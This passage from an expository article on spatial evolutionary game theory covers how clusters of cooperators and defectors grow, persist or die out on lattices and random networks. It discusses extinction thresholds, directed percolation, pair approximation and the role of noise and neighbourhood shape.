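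When T is between 5/4 and 4/3, all four neighbours copy the defector at once, forming a cross of five defectors. Each outer member of the cross then earns 3T and touches a cooperator who earns 4, so all four switch back in the next round and the cycle repeats. Szabó and Tőke note both gangs that do not change and gangs that change size in a regular cycle.

Without self-play, a lone defector earns 4T and, at any T above 1, spreads to its four neighbours to form a cross of five. The original defector, now at the centre, earns nothing, but it keeps defecting because it has no cooperating neighbour to copy. The outer defectors each earn 3T, more than the 3 earned by the best-paid cooperators they touch, so they keep defecting too. If T is below 4/3, the cross also stops growing, because every cooperator bordering it has a cooperating neighbour that earns 4, which is more than 3T.

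Whether a square block of defectors survives in this range depends on whether its side is odd or even. A 2 × 2 block disappears in one round, because each of its four members earns 2T and has a cooperating neighbour that earns 3. A 3 × 3 block loses its outer eight members, but the centre has only defectors as neighbours, so it survives and grows into a permanent cross. Larger squares lose their outer layer each round, so a 10 × 10 block vanishes but an 11 × 11 block does not.

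*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives an example on the eight-neighbour lattice with T between 7/5 and 5/3. Cooperators advance along both sides of a corner of defector territory, but three defectors at the corner survive. The defector at the tip touches five cooperators and earns 5T, more than any cooperator beside it, the highest of which earns 7.

### When defectors earn from each other

All of this assumes that P, the payoff for mutual defection, is zero. If it is positive, a defector also earns something from defecting neighbours, and the first step of the argument is false as stated. Schweitzer and colleagues worked out the incomes on the four-neighbour lattice for Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), averaged over a player's four games:

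| Cooperating neighbours | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector earns | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperator earns | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

A defector with no cooperating neighbours earns 1 per game here, more than a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour. That income does not directly protect the defector, because it has no cooperator beside it to compare itself with. Defectors benefit instead from the income that those at the border earn in games with the defectors behind and beside them.

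The argument still holds in a weaker form. A defector's income still falls whenever a neighbour starts defecting, but by T − P instead of T. A cooperator next to a defector earns at most 2.25 per game, so the defector falls behind only when it has one cooperating neighbour left and earns 2. With P = 0 and the other payoffs unchanged, that defector would earn 1.25. With P at 4/3 or more, it would never fall behind, and cooperators could not advance even along a flat edge. The first step of the argument should therefore be that a defector earns more from cooperators than from defectors. How far the rest of the argument works depends on the size of that difference.

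In the donation game, P is exactly zero, so a defector earns only from cooperators. But a cooperator bears a cost c for each neighbour, so on the four-neighbour lattice, one that touches a single defector earns 3b − 4c. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3b, which is always more, however large b is. A defector with two earns 2b, which is less only if b is more than 4c.

### Three meanings of "self-defeating"

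The claim that defection is self-defeating can mean three separate things: a defector earns less once its neighbours copy it, a group of defectors loses ground to cooperators, or defectors eventually die out. The examples below use the four-neighbour lattice without self-play unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Starting point | Defectors earn less as they spread | The group loses ground | Defectors die out |
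|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 block of defectors, copy-the-best, T = 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lone defector with self-play, pairwise copying without noise, T = 1.2 | Yes | Yes, from two back to one | No |
| Lone defector, copy-the-best, T = 1.2 | Yes | No, it grows to five | No |
| One 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors, eight neighbours, copy-the-best, T = 1.7 | Yes, mostly to zero | No | No |

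Segovia-Martin found cases like the last one above T = 5/3, where a few blocks of cooperators sometimes survived on a lattice of 10,000 sites. If a single 3 × 3 block remains, 16 defectors touch it and the other 9,975 earn nothing, the lowest possible payoff in the weak game. These 9,975 remain defectors permanently because they have no cooperating neighbour to copy. The 16 that touch the block don't copy a cooperator, since each one either earns more than every cooperator it touches or has a defecting neighbour that does.

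In the extreme case, a population made up only of defectors, everyone earns zero and no player ever changes strategy. Each player would earn 4 on the four-neighbour lattice if all of them cooperated. Low income threatens defectors only if some better-paid cooperators survive next to them, so the argument that defectors undermine themselves by spreading depends on first showing that clusters of cooperators can survive.

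Defectors can survive even when their larger groups shrink easily. Under pairwise copying, players switch one at a time, so defectors must be reduced to one before they can disappear. That last defector has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4T, while its neighbours earn 3, or 4 with self-play. At any T above 1 it earns more than they do, so without noise it never copies them, and defectors cannot die out with or without self-play. Extinction requires noise, or a rule such as copy-the-best that can convert several defectors at once.

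### Groups that do not span the system

In simulations with players who move, Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon (2014), in *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents*, found that a group of defectors could last only if it stretched across the whole system. Smaller groups all eventually died out, "independently of their size".

The players are disks that cannot overlap, on a continuous square surface whose opposite edges join. Each one plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with everyone whose centre lies within a fixed interaction radius. In each time step, players attempt short moves in random directions, which succeed only if there is room, and then everyone plays. Each player then picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in income. Most runs had 1,024 players, half of them cooperators at the start, with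 T = 1.1 and moves one hundredth as long as the interaction radius. The results are averages over at least 100 runs.

At first, cooperators declined everywhere because defectors easily exploited the small groups in the random starting pattern. The share of cooperators reached its lowest point after about 100 time steps. The surviving groups then grew, and the outcome depended on how crowded the surface was. In one series of runs, with an interaction radius a little under twice the typical spacing between players, the share of cooperators levelled off and stayed there if the disks covered more than about 37% of the area. With less crowding, it levelled off temporarily, at about 85% when coverage was just below the threshold, and then rose to 100%.

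Vainstein and colleagues measured how often a connected group of defectors spanned the system, which physicists call percolation. In the long run, the probability of such a group fell to zero at the same 37%. When they repeated the measurement for other interaction radii, the line where spanning groups of defectors disappeared closely followed the border between coexistence and full cooperation. Compact groups of cooperators can survive without spanning the system, but Vainstein and colleagues conclude that defectors coexist with cooperators only as a connected "sea", and that an isolated group of defectors either grows until it spans the system or dies out.

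Cooperation appeared only when the network of contacts among all players, both cooperators and defectors, spanned the system. This required an interaction radius about equal to the typical distance between players. Random movement detaches cooperators from the edges of their groups, and Vainstein and colleagues suggest that a detached cooperator survives more easily if another group is within reach. With a very large radius, each player meets so many others that the population becomes well mixed, and everyone defects.

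The match between the two lines is good evidence that lasting coexistence and spanning groups of defectors occur together in this model. The evidence for the claim about size is less direct, because it comes from runs that began with random patterns and ended with no isolated groups. Vainstein and colleagues did not place groups of chosen sizes among cooperators and follow them. Some small systems ended with only defectors because the few cooperators left after the initial decline died out by chance, but runs with up to 16,384 players indicated that this becomes rare in large systems. Vainstein and colleagues also varied T between 1.05 and 1.2 and tried several speeds, including no movement, but for these runs they report the share of cooperators, not the groups of defectors. They left open whether the same condition holds on lattices.

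### Small groups that persist

On lattices, a small, isolated group of defectors doesn't always grow or die out. The permanent cross of five defectors does neither, and nor does a lone defector that its neighbours never copy. Both examples depend on the copy-the-best rule, but two studies from 2026 also found small groups of defectors that persist under pairwise copying.

Both use the public goods game, in which group members decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor r and divides them equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. As on the lattice, players have one strategy at a time and change it by copying neighbours.

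Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, studied random networks in which every player has k neighbours and earns its income from a group made up of itself and those neighbours. A lone defector always earns 1 more than the cooperators next to it, because its group has as many contributors as theirs but it contributes nothing itself. Two adjacent defectors earn less than the cooperators beside them if r is above k + 1. With four neighbours and r = 6, a lone defector earns 4.8 and its neighbours earn 3.8. Two adjacent defectors earn only 3.6 each, while the cooperators beside them still earn 3.8.

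Without noise, a small group of defectors alternates between one member and two and moves through the network "like an inchworm". When two groups meet, they can merge and shrink back to a single small one. On a finite network, these mergers continue until only one group is left, which never disappears. In simulations with up to 100,000 players, the share of defectors fell in inverse proportion to time, as expected from this process. With noise, the last group can disappear, because a lone defector will sometimes copy a cooperating neighbour who earns less.

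These are the same gangs as Szabó and Tőke's, in a different game, and they have the same weakness. When r is above k + 1, a player gets back more from its own contribution than it put in, so it would do better to contribute, whatever its neighbours do. Self-play had the same effect, because it also gave cooperators a return from their own cooperation.

*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) gives a better test, using a ring of 1,000 players, each connected to the two nearest on either side. Each player belongs to five groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and a cooperator contributes 1 to each group. Players copy only neighbours who earn more. At r = 4, a cooperator contributes 5 and gets back 4 from its own contributions, so it would earn 1 more by defecting if no one else changed strategy.

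Manfredi and colleagues derived the incomes of defectors in a row surrounded by cooperators. At r = 4, their formulas give the following values for a defector at the end of the row (or the only one) and the best-paid cooperator it could copy:

| Defectors in a row | End defector earns | Best-paid cooperator in reach earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 10.2 |

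Each added defector lowers the income of the others. But the defectors at the ends of the row earn less than a cooperator within reach only once the row reaches four, and if it shrinks to three it is safe again. The defectors in the middle are safe at all four lengths. At r = 5, a row of three can shrink, but not a row of two. In the simulations, cooperators made up about 98% of the population at both values of r and never took over completely. Manfredi and colleagues call the remaining defectors a "hard core".

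The core disappeared when the model included conformity, a tendency to copy a neighbour more readily if its strategy is common in one's own neighbourhood. Even weak conformity was enough for full cooperation at r = 4 and r = 5. A lone defector earns more than any of its neighbours, but they all cooperate, so conformity eventually leads it to cooperate too, even though this lowers its income.

Falling income alone can't remove the last defectors in Vainstein and colleagues' model, because players there never copy someone who earns less. The other cause is probably that players have different numbers of contacts. On a lattice, where everyone has the same number, a lone defector always earns more than the cooperators beside it. In the runs described above, the number varied around an average of about eleven. At T = 1.1, a lone defector with nine contacts earns 9.9. A cooperator beside it with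 twelve contacts, eleven of them cooperators, earns 11, so the defector may copy it. A defector with many more contacts than its neighbours has the advantage instead, which matters on networks with hubs. Because the players keep moving, an isolated defector is likely to end up next to a better-connected cooperator eventually.

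## From single clusters to the whole population

A large lattice holds many clusters of cooperators at once. They drift, split, collide and vanish, and cooperators survive only if clusters grow and divide fast enough to replace the ones that disappear. Knowing whether a single cluster can persist or grow among defectors is not enough to predict whether cooperators will survive, so most of the evidence comes from simulations of whole populations.

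### The early fall and the recovery

Most simulations begin with cooperators and defectors scattered at random, and cooperation then usually falls before it rises. Vainstein and colleagues saw this pattern with moving players. Schweitzer and colleagues started a 40 × 40 lattice with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Soon the only cooperators left were in a few small clusters, which then spread until cooperators were the majority.

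Cooperation falls early on because randomly placed cooperators have no more cooperating neighbours, on average, than defectors do. On a four-neighbour lattice where half the players cooperate, that average is two for both, so in the weak game cooperators earn an average of 2 and defectors 2T, just as in a well-mixed population. Most of the cooperators lost are scattered ones, who earn little. Once they are gone, nearly all the remaining cooperators are in clusters, and most defectors have no cooperating neighbours. The clusters can then grow if the payoffs allow it.

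Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, call these two phases "enduring" and "expanding". They simulated 10,000 players under copy-the-best and varied the share who cooperated at the start. On the four-neighbour lattice, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, the final share of cooperators was highest when about 15% of players cooperated at the start. Most runs that began with fewer cooperators ended with only defectors. In runs that began with more, both strategies survived, but the final share of cooperators was lower than in the runs that began at 15%.

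A rough calculation explains the lower limit. At this cost, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators can grow on the four-neighbour lattice. If a random 15% of players start as cooperators, a lattice of 10,000 sites begins with about five such blocks (10,000 × 0.15⁴). At 5%, the expected number is 0.06, so most lattices begin with none.

The upper limit is more surprising. When 85% of players cooperated at first, many clusters survived the first phase, but according to Shigaki and colleagues they then hindered each other's growth and left defectors between them. This fits the payoffs, because a defector between clusters earns from both sides, and one with three cooperating neighbours always earns more than the cooperators beside it. Under copy-the-best, that defector never switches while its neighbours keep their strategies.

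Noise removes most of this dependence on the initial pattern. Szabó and Tőke found that under noisy pairwise copying, the long-run share of cooperators was the same from any starting pattern, because groups of defectors move around and annihilate each other instead of staying where they formed. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares a random start with a single central block of cooperators. In its prisoner's dilemma, the block gradually broke up and spread, and cooperators and defectors were still mixed after 5,000 steps. That model also includes feedback from the environment, so it is only loosely comparable.

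Without noise, clusters can keep colliding for an extremely long time. A lattice has a finite number of possible patterns, so under a deterministic rule it must eventually repeat one and enter a cycle. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022) follows a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators with one defector at the centre and T between 1.8 and 2, the range in which Nowak and May saw constantly changing patterns. The lattice went through 1,016,833,950 different patterns before it began to cycle. By then only 96 of the 9,801 players cooperated, in 12 small clusters. The steady share of about 0.318 that Nowak and May reported may therefore be temporary on a lattice of this size, but no ordinary simulation would run long enough to show this. Another run began with 5% cooperators scattered at random. It had no collisions and entered a cycle in the fourth round, after defectors had eliminated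 most of the cooperators.

### Three outcomes

Szabó and Tőke mapped the long-run outcome under noisy pairwise copying. They used four-neighbour lattices with self-play, from 200 × 200 to 1,000 × 1,000 sites, and raised T step by step. At K = 0.5 they found:

| Temptation | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2687 | Cooperators only |
| 1.2687 to 1.6644 | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Above 1.6644 | Defectors only |

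At K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to T = 1.8472. Their share falls continuously as T rises through the range of coexistence. At K = 0.1 and T = 1.4, for example, it was 51.5%. The share falls more steeply near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2, where the incomes of neighbouring players change order, and these drops become sharper as K decreases.

Each half of the usual explanation corresponds to one end of the range. Near the lower threshold, the last defectors live in small, moving clusters and keep reducing their own payoffs. The last cooperators, found near the upper threshold, live in scattered clusters and earn payoffs only from each other.

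With self-play, no player gains by defecting against its present neighbours until T reaches 1.25, so within the range of full cooperation, players are tempted to defect only when T is between 1.25 and 1.2687.

The upper threshold is also lower than single clusters would suggest. Suppose a cooperator has just advanced from a flat edge. With self-play, the defectors on either side of it earn 2T, while the cooperators behind them earn 4. If T is below 2, those defectors therefore tend to switch, and the row tends to fill in. Yet at K = 0.1, cooperators died out at T = 1.8472. Even when edges can advance in places, cooperators can die out if their clusters lose members elsewhere and break up.

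The difference was greater on the eight-neighbour lattice. With self-play and copy-the-best, flat edges advance up to T = 2. Under pairwise copying, where edges advance one player at a time, Szabó and Tőke found that cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5).

### Extinction as a dying epidemic

EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's collection of interactive simulations, illustrates how clusters multiply when cooperators are close to extinction. One example starts with a broad, straight strip of cooperators. Defectors cannot get through the straight edge, but cooperators can advance from it. As cooperators advance one by one, the edge becomes ragged, defectors invade, and small, compact clusters of cooperators break away and wander among the defectors. Growing clusters often divide in two, while shrinking ones usually disappear because their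 members have fewer cooperating neighbours to earn from.

Cooperators spread much as an infectious disease does. An infected person may infect somebody nearby or recover, and people catch the disease only from someone who has it. If each case leads to too few new ones, the disease dies out and cannot return. Cooperators likewise arise only next to other cooperators, and once the last one has gone, copying alone cannot bring them back.

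Physicists call the statistical pattern of such extinctions directed percolation. Percolation theory deals with whether a liquid can flow through a porous material along a connected route. In the directed version, the liquid can move only one way, such as downwards. If downwards represents later in time, each route is the history of a cluster. The route forks when the cluster splits, joins another when two clusters merge, and ends when the cluster vanishes. Survival means that at least one route continues indefinitely.

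Many models with different local rules behave identically near this kind of extinction. Szabó and Tőke cite a conjecture by the physicists Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen that this holds for all models with one spreading component and a single absorbing state. The lattice game has two absorbing states, but only one of them is within reach near each threshold. In two dimensions, the conjecture predicts that close to extinction

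share of cooperators ∝ (threshold − T)^0.58

If T moves half the remaining distance to the threshold, the share of cooperators falls to about 67% of its previous value. At a hundredth of the original distance, about 7% of the original share remains. The curve therefore gets steeper as cooperators die out, but it has no jump.

The simulations gave exponents of 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5, both consistent with 0.58 within statistical error. The disappearance of defectors at the lower threshold followed the same pattern at K = 0.5, with an exponent of 0.62, but did not follow a clear power law at K = 0.1. Szabó and Tőke attribute this to the gangs, which move, split and disappear at rates that depend on T in a strongly nonlinear way when there is little noise.

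These exponents are good evidence that the last cooperators disappear through the local spread and loss of clusters. But they don't indicate that the clusters must be compact, because epidemics and the disappearance of defectors produce the same exponents. The payoffs affect where the threshold lies but not the shape of the curve near it.

The same theory explains why thresholds are hard to measure. Near extinction, fluctuations grow, distant parts of the lattice become correlated, and the population takes longer to settle. On a small lattice, all the clusters may vanish by chance at a value of T where cooperators would survive on a larger lattice.

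### Survival without self-play

Hauert and Szabó studied extinction in the donation game, without self-play. They used four neighbours, K = 0.1 and random starting patterns. Near the threshold, they enlarged the lattice from 400 × 400 to 1,000 × 1,000 sites and averaged over as many as a million updates per player. Cooperators died out at r = c/(b − c) = 0.02112, with an exponent of 0.57, again consistent with directed percolation.

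The benefit must then be about 48 times the cost. (The paper's conclusion gives a factor of 20, which does not match its own threshold.) Hauert's single-block rule requires a benefit only four times the cost, so it underestimates the required benefit here by a factor of twelve.

One reason is that a cooperator who has just advanced from the edge of a cluster is in a weak position. It has one cooperating neighbour and, with payoffs scaled so that R = 1, earns 1 − 3r. The defector straight ahead of it earns 1 + r, which is 4r more. At the threshold, this difference is small compared with the noise, and the defector copies the cooperator in about 30% of comparisons. At r = 0.1 it would do so in fewer than 2%.

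Cooperation remains incomplete even when its cost is negligible. As r approaches zero, a player earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from the others, whichever strategy it uses. The average payoff per game then equals the share of cooperators, and Hauert and Szabó report an average of 0.635. More than a third of players still defect because cooperators help their competitors. When a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, the defector's includes a benefit from the cooperator, which received nothing in return.

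### Random graphs

Hauert and Szabó also replaced the lattice with a random regular graph, a network in which every player has the same number of neighbours (here four), drawn at random from the whole population. Cooperators did significantly better there than on the lattice. Doebeli and Hauert call this surprising because square blocks cannot form on a large random graph, so cooperators should have done worse if they depended on compact clusters to survive.

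The incomes of players at the edge may explain this. At r = 0.02, a player who has just joined the edge of a cluster of cooperators earns 0.94. On the lattice, the defectors on either side of this newcomer also touch the cluster, so they earn 2.04 each. If the newcomer compares itself with either of them, it almost certainly copies that defector. On a random graph, each of the newcomer's three defecting neighbours normally touches no other cooperator and earns only 1.02, and the newcomer copies such a defector in 69% of comparisons. Its chance of going back to defecting on its turn is therefore 52%, compared with 67% on the lattice.

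The lattice helps cooperators in a way that random graphs do not, because the two defectors beside the newcomer can copy the cooperators behind them and fill in the row. Cooperators still survive better on random graphs, which suggests that the first effect outweighs this one at this noise level, although Hauert and Szabó did not separate the two.

They also rewired 3% of the links of a square lattice at random, while keeping four neighbours for everyone. The level of cooperation was between those on the lattice and the random graph. Near the threshold where cooperators die out, their share fell linearly on both networks with random links, so halving the distance to the threshold halved the share. This is typical of systems in which long-range links prevent strong local correlations from building up.

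### Why pair approximation overestimates cooperation

Pair approximation is an attempt to calculate such outcomes without a simulation. It tracks how often neighbouring players share a strategy and derives everything larger from that. For three players in a row using strategies x, y and z, it sets

P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) × P(y, z) / P(y)

The method treats a player's neighbours as independent of each other once that player's strategy is known. Hauert explains in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that this suits a network that branches like a tree, but neglects loops, where two neighbours of a player are linked by another short route. The method should therefore work better on random graphs than on lattices.

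When cooperators are near extinction in the donation game with four neighbours, a defector next to a cooperator almost certainly has no other cooperating neighbour, so it earns 1 + r. The cooperator has three other neighbours, each of which cooperates with probability q.

| Other neighbours who cooperate | Cooperator earns | Its lead over the defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4r | −1 − 5r |
| 1 | 1 − 3r | −4r |
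| 2 | 2 − 2r | 1 − 3r |
| 3 | 3 − r | 2 − 2r |

The copying formula turns each lead into the probability that the defector copies the cooperator or the reverse. At the extinction threshold, both the number of cooperators and the number of links between them must stay constant. With K = 0.1, these conditions give q ≈ 0.56 and r ≈ 0.29. Hauert and Szabó obtained 0.290 from the full equations, nearly 14 times the simulated threshold of 0.02112. The approximation predicts that cooperators survive if the benefit is about 4.4 times the cost, but in simulations the benefit must be 48 times the cost.

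The table shows that the approximation goes wrong by giving a player who has just joined a cluster the same surroundings as a cooperator who has been there for a long time. A cooperator earns more than the defector beside it only if at least two of its other neighbours cooperate. With q = 0.56, this is true of 59% of the cooperators at the border. But a player who has just joined by copying a member of the cluster often has only that member as a cooperating neighbour.

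Loops in the network cause a second error. On a lattice, a defector in a notch of a cluster touches two or more of the cluster's members, but the approximation assumes that it touches only one. Hauert and Szabó emphasise this error and point out that the approximation gives the same answer for every network with four neighbours per player. Loops cannot be the only problem, because the approximation also overestimates cooperation on random graphs, which have hardly any short loops.

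Tracking larger groups of sites improves the predictions only away from the thresholds. Szabó and Tőke repeated the calculation with groups of four, five and six sites, the last of which has 20 unknowns. All three versions agreed reasonably well with the simulations in the middle of the range of coexistence, where pair approximation was clearly inaccurate. Near the extinction of cooperators, the four-site and six-site versions predicted a straight decline and the five-site version a sudden jump, while the simulations followed the power law. Correlations there extend across much of the lattice, and a calculation limited to six sites cannot describe them.

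### Invasion from a small seed

Starting with many randomly placed cooperators doesn't show how cooperation could begin when cooperators are rare. In *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation*, Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008) placed a few cooperators in a population of defectors and found that successful invasions have two stages. First, the cooperators and nearby defectors quickly reach a local balance. The mixture then spreads outwards at a steady pace, and the share of cooperators behind its front is a good estimate of their long-run share of the whole population.

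Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) followed the process in more detail in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, using the donation game on the eight-neighbour lattice. Players copy only neighbours who earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. They report that the noisy rule gives similar results. During the second stage, the number of cooperators grew with the square of time, as expected if a front moves outwards at constant speed in two dimensions.

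Behind the front, cooperators grew as one connected cluster with strips of defectors inside it when c/b was below about 0.06. Above that, defectors cut the cluster into many smaller, compact ones. More than half the population cooperated up to a c/b of about 0.1, but the share then dropped quickly, and cooperators died out near 0.15. To survive, they needed a benefit almost seven times the cost, again more than the factor of four in the single-block rule.

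The size of the seed mattered most when the cost was high. Fu and colleagues ran 1,000 invasions for each of three seeds (3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15) on a 125 × 125 lattice and counted an invasion as successful if cooperators reached the boundary. Small seeds often failed at costs where larger ones succeeded. As the seed grew, the chance of success came closer to a step function of the cost, with success nearly certain below 0.15 and failure certain above it.

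To describe the clusters, Fu and colleagues define a measure of shape:

g = (2I − O)/(2I + O)

I is the number of links between members of the cluster and O the number of links from members to defectors. Each inside link counts twice because it belongs to two members. The value is 1 if members have only cooperating neighbours, 0 if half their neighbours cooperate, and −1 for a lone cooperator. On the eight-neighbour lattice:

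| Cluster | Links inside | Links to defectors | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cooperators in a straight row | 8 | 56 | −0.56 |
| 3 × 3 block | 20 | 32 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 8 block | 210 | 92 | 0.64 |

The two blocks are equally square, but the larger one has a much higher g, so g reflects size as well as compactness. In the simulations, the average g always stayed above 0.5 as long as cooperators survived, which means they had at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. The smallest square block that reaches 0.5 is 6 × 6. The g of the 3 × 3 block, which persists well under copy-the-best, is far below 0.5.

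Fu and colleagues write that at a c/b of 0.14 cooperators need a minimum cluster of about 60 to survive. This figure comes from the average size of the clusters present once the population had settled, and the average gives large clusters more weight. Ten clusters of 10 and one of 100 would average 55 by this method, although the plain average is 18. The figure describes how large clusters typically are just before extinction, and smaller clusters can still survive. In the paper's own example at 0.14, a 5 × 5 seed of 25 cooperators succeeded.

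### Branching clusters in the snowdrift game

Compact clusters are a result of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and do not form in every game on a lattice. Fu and colleagues ran the same simulations with the snowdrift game, named after two drivers who are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If either of them clears it, both get home and gain b. Two cooperators share the cost c, and a lone cooperator pays all of it:

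R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b, P = 0

Since the best reply is the opposite of the other player's move, a well-mixed population settles into a stable mixture in which a fraction 1 − v cooperates, where v = c/(2b − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, v is 0.5, so half the population cooperates. Scaled so that R = 1, the payoffs are T = 1.5, S = 0.5 and P = 0.

On the eight-neighbour lattice with these payoffs, a cooperator at the tip of a branch, with one cooperating neighbour, earns 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. A defector that touches only this cooperator earns 1.5 and is likely to copy it, so the branch gets longer. In the donation game, the same cooperator earns b − 8c and the defector earns b, so the branch cannot grow from its tip. Defectors in recesses still do well in the snowdrift game. A defector that touches five cooperators earns 7.5, more than the 6.5 earned by a cooperator on a flat edge. Cooperators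 therefore advance at the tips, while defectors survive in the gaps between branches.

A lone cooperator with eight defecting neighbours can survive if v is at most 7/9, or about 0.78, because it earns 8(1 − v) while each of them earns 1 + v. Fu and colleagues found that cooperators died out close to this value and that the size of the seed made no difference. Above v of about 0.32, g was negative, so cooperators had more defecting than cooperating neighbours. Just below extinction, most clusters had only one or two members.

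The lattice structure that helps cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma often harms them here. In these simulations, it raised cooperation only when v was below about 0.1. At higher values, the share of cooperators was often more than ten percentage points lower than in a well-mixed population. Above 0.78 there were no cooperators, whereas up to 22% of a well-mixed population would have cooperated. Hauert and Doebeli had reported this effect in 2004. Doebeli and Hauert explain that branches have a long border with defectors, which exposes cooperators to more exploitation, and add that the result holds for different neighbourhood sizes and copying rules.

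Pair approximation predicted g much better in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, except near extinction. The thin branches that form in the snowdrift game contain few loops, so this result supports the view that loops cause part of the approximation's error. Adding a correction for groups of three players improved the predictions only slightly.

Fu and colleagues suggest using the patterns to identify which game real organisms such as microbes are playing. Compact patches would indicate a prisoner's dilemma, and thin branches a snowdrift game. The inference from branches is safer, because cooperators in their prisoner's dilemma simulations never formed branching clusters. A compact patch is weaker evidence, since cooperators in the snowdrift game also grow as one large connected cluster when the cost is low.

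## Noise, neighbourhood shape and movement

The number of neighbours alone does not determine how well a lattice protects cooperators. Szabó and colleagues showed this in 2005 by comparing three two-dimensional lattices on which every player has four neighbours, plays the weak prisoner's dilemma and uses noisy pairwise copying. The lattices differ in how a player's neighbours are linked to each other:

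- On the square lattice, no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other.
- The Kagome lattice consists of triangles that share corners. Each player belongs to two triangles, so its neighbours form two linked pairs.
- The clique lattice consists of groups of four in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Each player has three neighbours in its own group and one in another.

Simulations on lattices of up to 2,000 × 2,000 sites gave these extinction thresholds:

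| Lattice | Without noise | As noise increases |
|---|---|---|
| Square | T = 1 | Rises to a peak near K = 0.32, then falls back towards 1 |
| Cliques of four | T = 1 | Almost the same as on the square lattice |
| Kagome | T = 3/2 | Falls steadily |

Szabó and Szolnoki (2009), in *Cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma with two types of players*, found that cooperators on the square lattice can survive up to a temptation of about T = 1.08 at the most favourable noise level K. At T = 1.05, they survive at moderate K but die out if K is very low or high. Pair approximation is inaccurate at low K. As K approaches zero, it predicts that the threshold T for cooperators' survival rises to 2, but in simulations the threshold falls to 1.

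### Why overlapping triangles help

Both zero-noise thresholds, 1 and 3/2, follow from the small number of possible incomes. A cooperator next to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours. For any T between 1 and 3/2, the cooperator earns more than that defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours. Changing T within this range therefore doesn't change which of the two earns more, so without noise cooperators either survive up to T = 3/2 or die out as soon as T exceeds 1.

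Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case* (2006), explain how cooperators spread through triangles that share corners. Suppose one triangle of cooperators is surrounded by defectors:

1. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector next to the triangle earns T.
2. One of these defectors copies the cooperator it touches. The newcomer earns 1, and the cooperator it copied now earns 3.
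3. These two share a triangle with another defector, which touches both of them and earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, this defector can copy the cooperator who earns 3.
4. The second triangle now contains only cooperators. Its two new members earn 2 each and face defectors who earn T, so the process can repeat from there.

The newcomer seems more likely to go back to defecting before step 3 happens, although Vukov and colleagues consider the reverse order very likely. Three of the newcomer's four neighbours are defectors who earn more than it does, while only one of the remaining defector's four neighbours is a cooperator worth copying. The odds are therefore three to one that the newcomer switches back first. But the cooperators lose nothing in a failed attempt, because the original triangle is still intact and the process can start again.

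On the square lattice, a failed attempt to enlarge a group of cooperators can damage it. Suppose a defector next to a 2 × 2 block of cooperators starts cooperating. This raises the income of the block member behind it to 3. The defector beside the newcomer touches both the newcomer and a different block member, so it earns 2T, while that member still earns 2. The defector keeps defecting, and the member it touches may copy it. In a triangle, the extra income goes to a cooperator that the remaining defector also touches.

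The clique lattice has many triangles, but they don't help cooperators because each group of four is like a tiny well-mixed population. If j members of a group cooperate, a defector in it earns jT from them. A cooperator in the same group earns j − 1 from the other cooperators and at most 1 from its outside neighbour, for a total of at most j, so the defector always earns more. Without noise, a defector can therefore become a cooperator only by copying its one outside neighbour. If it does, it is likely to switch back by copying one of the remaining defectors in its group.

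### How noise can help

Without triangles to help them, cooperators on the square lattice need some noise. The straight and diagonal borders compared earlier show why. At T = 1.05, the cooperator scores 1.95 more than the defector at a straight border, but 0.10 less at a diagonal one.

| K | Defector copies cooperator, straight border | Defector copies cooperator, diagonal border |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.005% |
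| 0.32 | 99.8% | 42% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% |

With almost no noise, a payoff lead of 0.10 is as decisive as a lead of 1.95, so cooperators lose nearly every comparison at a diagonal border. At a noise level of K = 0.32, the small lead hardly matters but the large one still does, so cooperators keep their gains along straight edges and lose ground only slowly elsewhere. At K = 10, neither lead matters much, and cooperators lose the advantage they had from clustering.

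### Random graphs and the triangle conjecture

From these results, Szabó and colleagues conjectured that without noise cooperators survive only where overlapping triangles connect the whole system. Their preliminary runs supported this. Cooperators survived on the triangular lattice and the eight-neighbour square lattice, but died out on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. They reported one exception, a line on which each player plays the two nearest players on each side. The triangles overlap along the whole line, but as T rises the population switches abruptly from all cooperators to all defectors.

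Their list of supporting cases also includes the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours. But no two neighbours of a site on that lattice are neighbours of each other, so it has no triangles. If cooperators do survive there without noise, the lattice is a counterexample.

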